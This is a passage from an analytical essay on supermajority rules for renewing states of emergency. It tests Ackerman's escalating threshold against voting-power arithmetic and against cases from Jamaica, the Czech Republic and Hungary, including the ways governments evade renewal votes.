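At the 60 and 70 per cent thresholds, either opposition party can supply the missing votes, so the two can block renewal only by acting together. If the party of 30 demands a tax cut, the government can turn to the party of 15, and this competition should limit what either party can demand. The competition is weaker at 70 per cent, because a renewal that relied on the smaller party would fail if a single member of either partner fell ill or rebelled.

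At 80 per cent, the government needs the votes of the party of 30 to renew, and the votes of the party of 15 make no difference to the outcome. The Shapley–Shubik index, a standard measure of voting power, is based on every order in which the parties could join a coalition for renewal. A party is decisive in an order if its votes bring the total up to the threshold. At 60 and 70 per cent, the governing party is decisive in four of the six possible orders and each opposition party in one. At 80 per cent, the governing party and the party of 30 are decisive in three each, and the party of 15 in none.

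Ackerman writes that the escalator gives "smaller and smaller minority parties veto power". In this chamber the smallest party never gets a veto and loses the influence it had. The main opposition party gains influence because it no longer has a competitor. It is also the most likely to replace the government at the next election, so it has the most to gain from the government's failure.

In a legislature with only two parties, a governing party that cannot reach the threshold with its own members must negotiate with the opposition or win over individual opposition rebels. This is true at every stage, because no third party can supply the missing votes.

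### Ending too soon or too late

When voting on renewal, a legislature can mistakenly end a state of emergency that the country still needs or extend one that it no longer needs. A higher threshold makes the first mistake more likely and the second less likely, but by how much depends on how the opposition decides its vote.

The next table is for the same chamber, with the governing party's 55 members always voting for renewal. The other figures are invented to show four kinds of opposition.

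| How the 45 opposition members behave | Votes for renewal if the danger persists | Votes for renewal if it has passed | Thresholds that give the right result in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the evidence | 90 | 58 | 60, 70 and 80 per cent |
| Fear looking weak | 92 | 75 | 80 per cent |
| Distrust the government's evidence | 72 | 58 | 60 and 70 per cent |
| Always vote no | 55 | 55 | None |

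When opposition members fear looking weak, only the 80 per cent threshold ends an unnecessary emergency, but that threshold also ends a necessary one when they distrust the government's evidence. If the opposition always votes no, the threshold can't distinguish necessary emergencies from unnecessary ones. A simple majority would then renew every emergency and any of the higher thresholds would end every one, so raising the threshold would prevent unnecessary renewals only by ending necessary emergencies too.

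The right balance also depends on how much harm each mistake does. Suppose losing the powers during a real danger would be four times as harmful as keeping them for two months without need. If *p* is the probability that the danger persists, renewal is worthwhile when 4*p* > 1 − *p*, or when *p* is above 20 per cent. If the two harms were equal, *p* would have to be above 50 per cent. So if unnecessary powers do more harm as time passes, legislators should demand stronger evidence at later renewals that the danger persists.

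This supports a rising standard of proof, but it does not establish how many legislators should have to accept the proof. The share of members who vote for renewal does not measure the probability of danger. If 79 well-informed members think the risk is serious and 21 do not, the risk may well justify renewal, even though an 80 per cent threshold would block it. The objection is most serious where emergency powers are the only effective response to the danger, and much less serious where ordinary police powers would work nearly as well.

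In *Counting the Many* (2013), the political theorist Melissa Schwartzberg argues more generally that supermajority rules reduce some risks of majority decisions but bias judgements, usually in favour of existing law. Ackerman's rule is deliberately biased towards ordinary law, which returns when a renewal fails. His critics therefore have to show that this bias is too large for the danger in question, which is harder to do in general than for a particular emergency.

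### A check without a veto

Rogers and Bisarya, in *Constitutional Design After Backsliding*, also worry that supermajority rules let a small minority defeat a lasting majority and so encourage obstruction. They would let the opposition scrutinise and delay the government's measures, and mobilise the public against them, but not block them. They are writing about elected governments that dismantle democratic institutions, not about renewing emergencies, and some of their proposals fit emergencies better than others.

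Letting a minority delay a measure instead of blocking it works badly for emergency renewals. In Sweden, as few as ten members of parliament can force a 12-month pause on a bill that affects certain fundamental rights, and the bill has no effect until the pause ends. But an emergency is already in force when its renewal comes up. If the emergency lapses during the delay, the opposition effectively has a veto, and if it continues, the delay helps the government.

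Scrutiny is easier to transfer, and the opposition-led committees Ackerman proposes already provide it. But the government may have little reason to change course if there is no vote it can lose.

A third option is to require a minimum number of opposition votes. Thailand's constitution, for instance, requires 20 per cent of opposition members to consent to constitutional amendments. In the three-party chamber, a similar rule for emergencies would require a majority that included 9 of the 45 opposition members. These 9 could come from either opposition party, so party leaders would have to keep 37 members united to block renewal. At Ackerman's 80 per cent stage, the government needs 25 opposition votes, so 21 refusals are enough to block it. The quota is harder to abuse for obstruction, but a government can satisfy it more easily by courting a few friendly opponents. Jamaica's Senate works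 much like a chamber with a very small quota.

### Jamaica's two-thirds rule

Before 2011, the Jamaican government could extend a state of emergency with its own votes. A declaration lasted a month, and a majority of members of the House of Representatives could extend it for up to 12 months without the Senate's approval, according to the Jamaican Supreme Court's judgment in *Dayton Campbell v The Attorney General of Jamaica* (Morrison, Pettigrew-Collins and Wolfe-Reece, 2025).

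The Charter of Fundamental Rights and Freedoms, which Parliament added to the constitution in 2011, made this much harder. Under section 20, the governor-general, acting on the cabinet's advice, can declare an emergency for 14 days. The grounds include an imminent war, a natural disaster, and action on a scale likely to endanger public safety. Each extension can last up to three months and needs the support of two-thirds of all members of each chamber. Revoking a declaration early requires the same majority. The courts can decide whether the government made the declaration for a permitted purpose.

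The House has 63 elected members, so an extension needs 42 votes there. The Senate has 21 appointed members, so an extension needs 14. The prime minister chooses 13 senators and the leader of the opposition chooses eight, which leaves the government at least one vote short however many seats it wins in the House. But if every government senator votes yes, the opposition can block an extension in the Senate only when all eight of its senators vote no or stay away.

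### The three refusals

The opposition People's National Party (PNP) did not oppose the first extensions. In January 2018, Andrew Holness's Jamaica Labour Party government declared an emergency over killings in the parish of St James. All 51 members present in the House voted to extend it, according to the Office of the Prime Minister's *Parliament Votes to Extend State of Public Emergency* (2018). In October, all 47 members present voted to extend it again, to the end of January 2019, according to WIC News' *House approves resolution to extend St James SOE* (2018). By then the government had also declared emergencies in St Catherine North and parts of Kingston.

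| Date of House vote | Area | House vote (42 needed) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 January 2018 | St James | 51–0 | Extended |
| 16 October 2018 | St James | 47–0 | Extended |
| 11 December 2018 | St James | 33–21 | Fell nine votes short in the House |
| 23 November 2021 | Seven police divisions | 46–2 | Fell one vote short in the Senate |
| 22 November 2022 | Seven parishes | Passed | Fell one vote short in the Senate |

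In December 2018 the PNP voted against extending any of the three emergencies. Its leader, Peter Phillips, said Jamaicans did not need a state of emergency to feel safe. The Gleaner's *Opposition says it will not support extension* (2018) reports that he wanted the security forces to rely on cordons, searches and ordinary arrests, and offered to support any reasonable measure. Holness pointed to a large fall in murders that year. The emergencies lapsed on three different dates in January 2019.

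The second refusal came in November 2021, after the government declared emergencies in seven police divisions and asked for three more months. The Gleaner's *State of Emergency extension blocked after Senate vote* (2021) records 13 senators in favour, three against and five absent. Mark Golding, who by then led the PNP, called emergencies a failed strategy. He argued that hardened criminals left for other parts of the island, according to Our Today's *Opposition defends stance after SOE extension crumbles in Senate*. Holness accused the opposition of playing politics, and it accused him of moving the country towards a police state.

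A year later, the government declared an emergency in seven parishes and asked to extend it by 46 days. All eight opposition senators voted no, according to Jamaica Observer's *SOEs derailed as Opposition senators vote against extension* (2022). Golding had argued that the emergency was unconstitutional and that its regulations and the tribunal meant to monitor it were flawed. Jamaicans for Justice, a human rights group, wanted the government to publish the tribunal's membership so that detainees could object to their detention, according to Global Voices' *Will more states of emergency in Jamaica curtail gang-related crime* (2022).

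The PNP's record does not fit pure obstruction very well. The party had voted for several extensions in 2018, and at least one opposition senator must have supported each new extension between May 2019 and October 2020, because none could have passed otherwise. Its public reasons for opposing extensions all concerned the emergencies themselves, and contemporary reports mention no unrelated demands.

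But partisanship probably played some part. The opposition senators acted together in 2021 and 2022, although a single defector would have changed the result. The PNP could also change its position whenever that suited it politically, and sincere doubts and electoral calculation can easily lead to the same vote. The Jamaican votes therefore show that a minority can end powers that most legislators want, but they are not a good example of a minority trading its votes.

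The events of 2018 also resemble Ackerman's prediction that some legislators would support an emergency at first and later decide it had gone on long enough. The PNP did this after the emergency in St James had lasted almost 11 months, even though the threshold had never risen.

### The same votes under a rising threshold

The refusals of 2021 and 2022 came at the first vote, when an escalating rule would have required only a simple majority. In 2021 the government had 46 votes in the House and 13 in the Senate, enough even for a threshold of 60 per cent of all members (38 and 13). Leaving aside Ackerman's requirement of a terrorist attack, his timetable would have let the government continue the emergency for just over four months without opposition votes. At 70 per cent it would have needed the votes of two opposition senators. Under Jamaica's actual rule, the emergency ended after two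 weeks.

So these refusals are evidence of what can happen under a high fixed threshold, but only weak evidence against one that starts low. They also illustrate Ackerman's reason for starting low, since a government with nearly three-quarters of the House could not keep its emergency powers for a third week.

The December 2018 vote on St James is a closer parallel to a late renewal under Ackerman's rule, which by then would have required 80 per cent, or 51 members of the House if the percentage is of all seats. On that count, the St James emergency would already have ended in October, when 47 members voted for it, none voted against and 16 were absent. The vote would have fallen four short, though the government could presumably have brought in more members if it had needed them.

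### Whether a blocking party pays

Defenders of a supermajority rule can reply that voters will punish a party that blocks an extension if disaster follows. Ackerman expects a similar fear of blame to make doubtful legislators vote yes at first. An opposition that fears blame should refuse only when fairly sure the country no longer needs the powers.

For this to work, voters have to know who blocked the extension, and Jamaica's government made sure they did. In 2021 the president of the Senate, Tom Tavares-Finson, said that two members of the House and three unelected senators had put the country in "grave danger", and called for a review of the two-thirds requirement.

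Besides those five, another five senators helped block the extension by being absent. In the House, only two opposition members were still present for the vote. A year later, Golding spoke against an extension in the House, then left before the vote. When a rule counts absences as refusals, a party can block renewal with few of its members voting against it. Jamaican senators are also not elected, so voters could punish only their party.

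It is unclear whether the 2018 refusal lost the PNP votes. Holness's party had 33 seats in the House when the PNP refused to extend the emergencies that year, and at least 46 in 2021, after the 2020 general election. But the PNP had since allowed several extensions, the election took place during a pandemic, and many other issues affected the result. The PNP refused extensions twice more after the election.

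Voters also have to believe that the blocked extension would have prevented the disaster, and they cannot observe what would have happened. If they do believe it, fear of blame restrains sincere opponents as well as obstructive ones, so a minority that expects punishment may keep renewing emergencies that it thinks unnecessary. Fear of blame therefore reduces the risk of blocking a needed extension but increases the risk of approving an unnecessary one.

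### What the crime figures can show

Both sides used crime figures to argue about whether the extensions were necessary. In WIC News' *PM Holness statement to Parliament on the expiration of States of Emergency* (2018), the prime minister gives a total of 1,287 murders for 2018, 21.9 per cent fewer than in 2017 but only 4.9 per cent fewer than in 2016. His percentages imply about 1,350 murders in 2016 and 1,650 in 2017, so much of the fall may have been a return to normal after an unusually bad year. Governments tend to declare emergencies after such years, which makes the emergencies look more effective than they are.

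In 2022 Holness said Jamaica had recorded 12 murders in the week of 13 to 19 November, the lowest weekly number since 2015. The emergency began on 15 November, so two of those seven days came before it, and a single week would prove little about its effect.

Morrison and colleagues doubted that the emergencies reliably reduced crime, but some of their evidence is weak too. They noted that the Kingston West police division had 31 per cent more murders between 1 January and 10 February 2023 than a year earlier. An emergency was in force there for only the first 10 of those 41 days, so it could have failed, or killings could have increased after it lapsed.

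The judges also pointed out that St James had more murders than any other police division in 2023, with 169 by mid-November, despite repeated emergencies since 2018. But the government kept declaring emergencies there because it was so violent. Judging the effect of the emergencies would require knowing how many murders there would have been without them.

Golding later observed that Jamaica's murder rate had fallen without states of emergency, as Caribbean National Weekly reported in 2025. This is decent evidence that they are not essential for reducing murder, but it does not show that the earlier ones had no effect.

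The refusals could support a better study, since the three emergencies that lapsed in January 2019 ended because of a vote and not because killings had fallen. Researchers could compare killings in each area before and after the lapse with killings over the same months in similar areas that had no emergency. They would still have to allow for criminals moving between areas, which is how Golding explained the lack of a national improvement.

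### Two weeks at a time

After the Senate refused to extend the November 2022 emergency, the government declared new ones. The old emergency expired on 29 November. The governor-general declared another in the same areas on 6 December, and a third on 28 December, eight days after the second expired. Each of the three lasted two weeks, and the government did not ask Parliament to extend the December declarations.

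The government had wanted the emergency to run from 15 November to 14 January, or 61 days. Three separate declarations gave it emergency powers for 42 of those days without any opposition votes. The opposition's veto therefore interrupted the emergency more than it ended it, and the government declared another in February 2023.

Jamaican courts had already begun to limit these emergencies. In 2020 the Supreme Court heard habeas corpus applications from people detained during the emergencies of 2019 and 2020, and held that the situation behind their detention did not qualify as an emergency under section 20. The opposition had helped to approve extensions in that period, which suggests that a cross-party majority does not guarantee that an emergency is lawful.

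In June 2022 the Supreme Court also ruled that regulations for the 2018 emergency in St James had violated the constitution and the rights of Roshaine Clarke, a former detainee. One regulation restricted the movement of anyone suspected of acting against public safety or the preservation of the peace. The court thought this far too broad, because it treated someone who had committed a minor offence like someone caught with an illegal gun. The ruling came within hours of a new declaration for St Catherine, according to The Gleaner's *Gov't 'committed' to following Constitution, Attorney General says* (2022). It gave Golding some legal support when he objected to the emergency regulations that November.

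Dayton Campbell, the PNP's general secretary, brought the largest case. In May 2025 Morrison and colleagues ruled that the declarations on 14 dates between January 2018 and February 2023 were void. They defined a public emergency as sudden and unexpected, and thought that years of high crime did not qualify. They concluded from the police evidence that the government was using emergencies as a standard method of policing. They also found the measures disproportionate, noting that the government had imposed emergencies on the whole parish of St Ann although the police were mainly worried about a few communities in its north-east.

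On this reading, the PNP was right to refuse the three extensions and should have refused the earlier ones too. The House had even voted unanimously to extend an emergency that the government had no power to declare.

On the separate question of the repeated declarations, the government argued that a new declaration was legally different from an extension, so it did not need the approval of two-thirds of Parliament. The judges replied that the two-thirds rule would be useless if the government could continue an emergency after a break of a few days. They held that the government could not declare another state of emergency within days of the last one unless a new emergency had arisen.

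They applied this reasoning to the declarations of 15 November, 6 December and 28 December 2022. The reasoning fits the last two well, but it is harder to see how the first could have evaded the Senate's refusal, since the Senate did not vote until ten days later.

The government appealed and asked for an urgent hearing. It warned that the ruling weakened its ability to respond to crises and exposed it to lawsuits, and the appeal still had no hearing date in January 2026 (The Gleaner, 2026).

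A later decision on Trinidad and Tobago may help Jamaica's government. In November 2026 the Judicial Committee of the Privy Council, which also hears final appeals from Jamaica, upheld Trinidad's 2011 emergency over gang violence. But its summary, quoted in The Rio Times' *Court Upholds Trinidad's 2011 Emergency Rule* (2026), describes a "sudden and extreme outbreak" of violence, while the Jamaican judges objected to emergencies over a problem that had lasted for years. The Privy Council also noted that a simple majority of Trinidad's House could have ended the emergency at any time, whereas Jamaica requires two-thirds of both chambers.

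## Evasion: new declarations, substitute laws and permanent powers

Jamaica's government used repeated two-week declarations to get much of what Parliament had refused it. A government that cannot win a renewal under an escalating supermajority rule can also make a new declaration under the emergency law, use a different law already in force, ask the legislature for a new law, or act without legal authority.

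### Four ways around the vote

Re-declaration means declaring a new emergency after the old one lapses. The government gets all its emergency powers back, and the approval process restarts at its lowest threshold. The government must still announce the emergency and give reasons for it, which is awkward if the legislature has just rejected the same reasons.

Substitution means using another law that grants similar powers but doesn't require the same votes, and may not require a renewal vote at all. South Africa's government did this when it imposed its lockdown under disaster law. A government that does this has to publish its orders and, if someone sues, show that the law covers them, but it never has to tell the public that the country is in a state of emergency.

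A government can also ask the legislature to turn emergency powers into permanent law before renewing them requires a larger majority. This takes a bill, a debate and a vote, all in public. But a simple majority is usually enough, and the vote may come while people are still frightened. Trinidad and Tobago's special operations law and the permanent renewal of most of the PATRIOT Act's temporary provisions both roughly followed this pattern.

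Finally, a government can act without legal authority. If it does so openly, like the president in Ackerman's example who ignores a lost vote, it has to justify itself to the courts, its own officials and the public. Acting in secret lets it avoid this until someone finds out.

Ackerman discusses a suggestion by the legal scholars Oren Gross and Mark Tushnet that officials in a crisis might do better to break the law openly than to stretch it. Open lawbreaking would set no legal precedent, and officials would risk punishment unless the public later approved of their actions. Ackerman thought this too dangerous after a terrorist attack, because officials who treated lawlessness as a virtue might stoke the panic to prolong it.

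### Why a harder vote makes evasion more attractive

Suppose a government values two more months of emergency powers at 100 points. Evading the vote is worth 40 points, because the substitute powers may be weaker and a court may strike them down. If the government holds the vote and loses, evasion is worth only 20, because the government would then be openly defying the legislature. If its chance of winning is *p*, holding the vote is worth 100*p* + 20(1 − *p*). These point values and the chances in the table are invented.

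| Majority needed | Chance of winning | Value of holding the vote | Value of evading it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 95% | 96 | 40 |
| 60 per cent | 70% | 76 | 40 |
| 70 per cent | 45% | 56 | 40 |
| 80 per cent | 15% | 32 | 40 |

The government does better to hold the vote at every stage before 80 per cent, and to evade it at that stage. With these numbers, it switches to evasion when its chance of winning falls below 25 per cent. Being able to evade after a defeat also becomes more valuable as the threshold rises, adding one point to the value of holding the vote at the simple majority stage and 17 points at 80 per cent.

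Governments that expect to lose will therefore tend to avoid the vote, as Trinidad and Tobago's may have done when it let two emergencies lapse just before extending them would have required a three-fifths majority. Judging the rule by the number of lost votes would miss these cases.

A high fixed threshold also tempts a government to evade the renewal vote from the start. A rising threshold delays that temptation, but it lets the government estimate months ahead when it will no longer have enough votes to renew the emergency. That gives ministers time to draft a permanent law while they still have emergency powers.

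### The Czech emergency of February 2021

The Czech Republic provides an unusually well-documented case of re-declaration. Czech constitutional law lets the government declare an emergency for up to 30 days without parliament's approval. Extending it requires the consent of the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house, by a simple majority of the deputies present rather than a supermajority. The Chamber can also cancel an emergency.

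On 11 February 2021, Andrej Babiš's minority government asked the Czech lower house to extend the COVID-19 state of emergency by 30 days. Only 48 of the 106 deputies present voted in favour, six too few, according to Brno Daily's *State of Emergency in the Czech Republic To End On Sunday*. The health minister had predicted that hospitals could collapse within a fortnight. The opposition replied that the government had had plenty of time to write a new legal framework for the epidemic, according to Radio Prague International's *Lower house refuses to extend state of emergency*.

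Without an emergency, the health ministry could still issue rules under the Public Health Act, and regional governors could declare a "state of danger" in their own regions. The governors thought these powers inadequate. On 14 February, hours before the emergency ran out, the heads of all 14 regions asked for a new one, with conditions, according to Brno Daily's *Government Declares New State of Emergency At Request of Regional Governors* (2021). The government declared it for 14 days from midnight.

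On 18 February the Chamber voted to end the new emergency when a new pandemic law took effect, or on 27 February at the latest. The Czech government's *Předkládací zpráva* (2021), a cabinet paper, argued that the deputies had accepted that the emergency was justified until then. This reading is generous, but the deputies did choose to leave the emergency in place for another week or so rather than cancel it immediately.

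The Czech government then declared a third emergency in a row, for 30 days from 27 February. It gave its reasons in *Důvody pro vyhlášení nového nouzového stavu* (2021): average daily new cases had risen from 8,125 on 16 February to 10,258, and a more contagious variant was spreading. The government also claimed that its conclusion matched the Chamber's opinion of 26 February. It said it had chosen 30 days because that was the longest emergency it could declare without the Chamber's consent.

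Thirty-five senators challenged the declaration of 14 February. The Czech Constitutional Court ruled that it had no jurisdiction, according to the summary of its *Decision Pl. ÚS 12/21 of 16 March 2021* (2021). The judges reasoned that a declaration containing no specific measures is a political act, which the Chamber should review.

In a non-binding opinion, the court added that when the Chamber refuses an extension, the government may not immediately declare a new emergency unless circumstances have changed substantially. This applies even when a governor requests one, because the governor must first have declared a state of danger and the government must judge for itself whether an emergency is necessary. Five judges dissented.

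The opinion suggests that the government acted unconstitutionally on 14 February, unless it could show a substantial change in the three days after the vote. But the court could not overturn the declaration, and the emergency had ended more than two weeks before the ruling.

The deputies who refused the extension could also cancel the new emergency, because that too required only a simple majority. Under an escalating rule, a small minority may be able to block a late renewal. That minority could not cancel a new declaration, so it would depend on the courts or on a rule against re-declaration.

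### Cole's objection

The Czech government kept to the emergency law, but David Cole doubted that an American president would need to. *In Case of Emergency* (Cole, 2006), his review of Ackerman's book for The New York Review of Books, argued that officials could still claim extraordinary powers under other legal authorities, whatever thresholds Ackerman's law set.

Cole pointed out that the United States already had emergency powers in 2001. President George W. Bush declared an emergency 12 days after the attacks and used it to freeze the assets of people he called terrorists. His administration still invoked war powers, tapped phones without warrants and held prisoners indefinitely without outside contact. An attack can both cause an emergency and start a war, so having emergency powers does not stop a president from using war powers too. Cole saw no reason to think that a power to detain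 suspects for 45 days would have prevented these actions.

The history is not quite conclusive, because the emergency powers of 2001 did not include the mass detention that Ackerman proposed. A president with that power might have felt less need for others, but only in the first months. Once renewal required an 80 per cent majority, a president who still wanted to detain suspects would have a strong reason to look for another legal basis.

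Immigration law had already provided a substitute. *The Priority of Morality* (Cole 2004) recounts that after September 11 the attorney general, John Ashcroft, promised to use every law he could, including immigration law, to lock up suspected terrorists. By January 2004 the government had detained more than 5,000 foreign nationals. Cole wrote in his 2006 review that none of them stood convicted of a terrorist offence.

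It can also be hard to tell whether a government is substituting another legal power or acting without authority. When Bush signed a ban on cruel treatment of detainees, he attached a statement claiming that as commander in chief he could violate it. Whether he had another legal authority or none depended on whether that claim was correct.

### When narrower powers count as success

Some of what looks like evasion may be the rule working as intended. If losing a vote forces a government to give up curfews and rely on limits on shop opening, people have regained much of their freedom, and the government has kept only the powers it can justify under ordinary law.

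The Czech pandemic law shows what such a trade might look like. It let the authorities restrict shops, public transport, universities and public events, but did not allow blanket curfews or compulsory work. Its restrictions on events did not apply to demonstrations protected by the law on assembly. It also provided a legal framework for the epidemic, which the opposition had wanted.

But a narrow power with no expiry date could do more harm over ten years than a broad one does in two months. A substitute law is also less of a success if the government obtains it without persuading anyone outside its own party, as happened with Trinidad and Tobago's special operations law. The Czech government declared the pandemic law too weak before anyone had tried it, and used the emergency law again.

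### What each remedy leaves open

The table compares four remedies with the four kinds of evasion.

| Remedy | Re-declaration | Substitution | Permanent law | Acting without authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-down rule | Harder for some months | Open | Open | Open |
| Ban on re-declaring on the same facts | Closed if a court can judge the facts | Open | Open | Open |
| Exclusive emergency procedure | Open | Closed for powers that the clause covers | Closed only if the clause is in the constitution | Open |
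| Court enforcement | Depends on the rule the court enforces | Depends on the rule the court enforces | Open unless the new law is unconstitutional | Closed if victims can reach a court and the government obeys |

The step-down rule, which lowers the threshold for a new emergency only gradually, has the advantage that nobody has to judge the facts. But a government can wait for the threshold to fall, which takes six months at most under Ackerman's timetable. The rule also does not cover the period before the first vote. In the Czech Republic, a government could declare a 30-day emergency, let it expire and declare another without ever asking the Chamber for its consent.

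A drafter could close this gap by limiting the total number of days a government may use emergency powers without a vote, for instance to 30 in any six months. But a government that had used up its days would need a vote before it could respond to a real second attack.

A ban on re-declaring an emergency on the same facts would still allow a new declaration after a new attack, because the attack is a new fact. The Czech judges proposed essentially this test, and Jamaica's Supreme Court applied a similar one. The test is harder to apply in an epidemic or a wave of crime, where the facts change every week. The Czech government claimed a "substantial change" in February, before the court had published its opinion. Daily cases had risen by about 26 per cent in the period the government cited, but ministers had warned of a rise like this before the Chamber refused the extension.

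A court could ask whether the legislature knew about the risk when it voted. By that standard, the rise in cases would be a weak reason for a new emergency, but a far more contagious variant might be a better one. The two remedies could also be combined, so that the high threshold would stay in force for some months after a lost vote unless a court found that the government faced a new danger.

Neither remedy prevents governments from using other laws instead. In his 2004 reply to Cole, Ackerman accepted that a president with stronger powers under other laws would not ask Congress to declare an emergency. He proposed that the emergency law should also repeal powers incompatible with it. At a minimum, he wanted the president's remaining powers, taken together, to be significantly weaker than those available in a declared emergency, a condition he calls "operational primacy". An exclusivity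 clause would go further by stating that certain powers, such as detaining people without charge for more than a few days, are available only through the emergency procedure.

Such a clause would be hard to write. Immigration offices need some power to detain people in ordinary times, and officials can use that power for other purposes in a crisis. Congress also cannot repeal powers that the Constitution gives the president directly. Ackerman saw that if the Supreme Court found a broad detention power in the president's role as commander in chief, Congress would struggle to make the emergency law the more attractive option. Tribe and Gudridge worried that reviewing so many laws at once would produce inconsistencies, and that the political agreement behind the reform might collapse.

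The clause could also leave a government with too little power. If South Africa had reserved lockdowns for declared emergencies, the government might have been unable to impose one in 2020, because it can declare an emergency only when doing so is necessary to restore peace and order. An exclusivity clause therefore needs an emergency law covering every danger that might require the reserved powers.

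None of this stops a legislature from making the powers permanent, unless the constitution reserves them for emergencies. A constitution could instead give every law passed during an emergency an expiry date, forcing the legislature to reconsider it in calmer times. In a related suggestion, Ackerman advised Congress to postpone any debate on emergency legislation if there had just been another attack.

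All these remedies depend on courts. Ackerman expects judges to be bolder once the legislature has ended an emergency, because they no longer have to decide whether the danger has passed. This should help against a president who openly ignores a lost vote. It would not have helped the Czech senators, whose court refused to review the declaration. A drafter who wants courts to enforce the rule should therefore give them a deadline for deciding and explicit power to annul a declaration.

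Courts can do little about secret detentions, because a prisoner whom no lawyer can find will struggle to challenge the detention. Tribe and Gudridge noted that in January 2004 the Supreme Court declined to review the government's refusal to name nearly 1,000 foreigners arrested after September 11. South Africa's rule that the state must publish the names of emergency detainees would help, provided it also covered people detained under other laws.

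## Dominant parties and Hungary's 2020 Coronavirus Act

A supermajority rule protects the opposition only when the government needs opposition votes. A party with 70 per cent of the seats can meet a 60 per cent threshold on its own, as South Africa's ANC could have done until 2019. A party with enough seats to amend the constitution can also remove the threshold.

Hungary has never had an escalating supermajority rule, but its recent history is a good test of this objection. Since 2010 the governing party and its allies have usually held two-thirds of the seats, which is enough to amend the constitution. Between March 2020 and May 2026 the country was out of a state of emergency for less than five months.

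### The state of danger

In March 2020, Prime Minister Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, and its Christian Democrat allies held 133 of the 199 seats in the National Assembly, the minimum for a two-thirds majority. So they could pass "cardinal" laws, which cover sensitive subjects such as elections and the courts and require a two-thirds vote of the members present.

In Bąk's *Q&A with Miklós Szánthó about Hungary's 'state of danger'* (2020), Szánthó, the director of a think tank close to the government, explained that the constitution provided for six kinds of special legal order, of which the "state of danger" was the mildest. According to the Venice Commission's *Observatory on emergency situations*, the government could declare a state of danger without a vote after a natural disaster or industrial accident. *Government Decree 40/2020 on the declaration of state of danger* (Hungarian Government,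 2020) declared one on 11 March because of COVID-19, the first to cover the whole country.

The state of danger had no expiry date, and the government decided when to end it. The government's emergency decrees, however, lapsed after 15 days unless the Assembly authorised an extension. The Assembly's control over how long the measures lasted depended on this automatic lapse.

### What Act XII changed

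The Hungarian National Assembly's *Act XII of 2020 on the containment of coronavirus* (2020) reversed this default. Section 3 authorised the government to extend its decrees until the state of danger ended, unless the Assembly withdrew the authorisation, which it could do at any time. Opponents of a decree now needed a majority to stop it, but the opposition parties had only a third of the seats.

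Section 2 let the government use decrees to suspend Acts of Parliament, depart from them and take "other extraordinary measures". The measures had to be necessary and proportionate for fighting the epidemic and its harmful effects. The listed aims included the stability of the economy, so the government still had broad discretion.

The Act also created new criminal offences. Spreading falsehoods about the virus or the measures against it could bring up to five years in prison, according to The Jakarta Post's *Hungary's Orban gets sweeping new powers in virus fight* (2020). The Act suspended by-elections and referendums. The newspaper reported that no elections could be held during the emergency, but the Act's text did not go that far, and Hungary held a general election in April 2022 with a state of danger in force.

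The open-ended extension does not seem to have needed a two-thirds vote. Section 9 of the Act lists its cardinal provisions, including the wide decree power and the ban on by-elections, but omits section 3, which contains the extension. A government with a narrow majority could presumably have extended ordinary emergency decrees indefinitely, although it could not have obtained the wider powers. An escalating rule would need to cover votes to prolong emergency powers as well as votes to grant them.

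### Four-fifths, then two-thirds

The opposition had one chance to delay the bill, on 23 March, when the government asked the Assembly to set aside its normal procedure and vote the next day. This required a four-fifths majority. The motion failed with 137 votes for and 52 against, according to Portfolio's *Opposition parties block rushed vote on 'Lex Covid'* (2020). Daily News Hungary's *Opposition votes against deviating from house rules* reports that the opposition objected to the lack of a time limit. The Assembly then voted 152 to 31 for a slower fast-track procedure, which needed only a two-thirds majority.

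A minority had won a vote with the same threshold as Ackerman's final stage and used it to ask for an end date, but it gained only a week's delay. Orbán made clear that he could pass the bill without the opposition, so he had little reason to offer a concession just to pass it sooner.

The delay did leave a legal gap before the Act took effect on 31 March. The decree declaring the emergency had expired on 26 March, according to *The COVID-19 pandemic*, a special issue of a medical law journal. The Act retroactively confirmed the government's emergency decrees.

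The Assembly passed the Act on 30 March by 137 votes to 53. *Hungary approves extra government powers, with no end date* (Gorondi, 2020) reported that the Act needed 133 votes, two-thirds of all members. The bill, *A koronavírus elleni védekezésről* (Hungarian Government, 2020), required two-thirds of the members present, which was 127 with 190 members voting. The next table shows how the same vote would have fared at other thresholds.

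| Threshold | Votes needed, all 199 members | Result with 137 | Votes needed, 190 votes cast | Result with 137 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 per cent | 120 | Passes | 114 | Passes |
| Two-thirds | 133 | Passes | 127 | Passes |
| 70 per cent | 140 | Fails by 3 | 133 | Passes |
| 80 per cent | 160 | Fails by 23 | 152 | Fails by 15 |

The government would have met a 70 per cent threshold if the rule counted votes cast. If the rule counted all members, the government would have needed three more votes, which a few independents might have supplied. At 80 per cent, it would have needed an agreement with part of the opposition.

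Ackerman's rule would have required only a simple majority in March. If the same 137 members had supported every renewal, they would have met the 60 per cent threshold in mid-May but fallen short of the 70 per cent threshold in mid-July. The government ended the emergency in June, before the second of these votes. An escalating rule would therefore have required the government to win another vote, but would not have ended the first emergency any sooner.

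### The government's defence and its critics

The Act's preamble says that the epidemic might prevent the Assembly from meeting. This was a reasonable concern in March 2020, since a requirement to vote every 15 days is dangerous if members cannot attend. The *Briefing from the Ministry of Justice* (2020) added that ordinary solutions had proved inadequate and that every EU country had taken exceptional measures.

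President János Áder signed the Act the same day. According to Index (2020), he argued that the authorisation was not indefinite because it would end with the epidemic, and not unlimited because every measure had to serve the fight against the virus. Orbán promised that Parliament would get all its powers back afterwards.

The Hungarian Helsinki Committee (2020), a human rights group, considered the authorisation unlimited in time and argued that it failed to meet requirements that followed from the constitution. Amnesty International's director in Hungary said the law created an "indefinite and uncontrolled state of emergency" (Amnesty International, 2020). Before the vote, the European Commission and the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe had asked for a time limit and parliamentary oversight (Insight Hungary, 2020).

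"Uncontrolled" was too strong, because the Assembly could still meet and withdraw the authorisation, and the Constitutional Court remained open. But withdrawing it required votes from the governing parties. Áder's argument has a similar weakness, because an authorisation that ends with the epidemic has no fixed end if the government decides when the epidemic is over.

The Assembly could have addressed the preamble's concern about attendance without an open-ended authorisation by approving a few months at a time, as it did in November 2020 when it approved 90 days. A critic quoted by ECRE, a European network of refugee organisations, said the government had ignored compromises that would have made the bill acceptable to the opposition. The critic found this hard to understand if, as the government claimed, it did not intend to exploit its powers. A simple explanation is that a party with two-thirds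 of the seats didn't need to compromise.

### What replaced the first emergency

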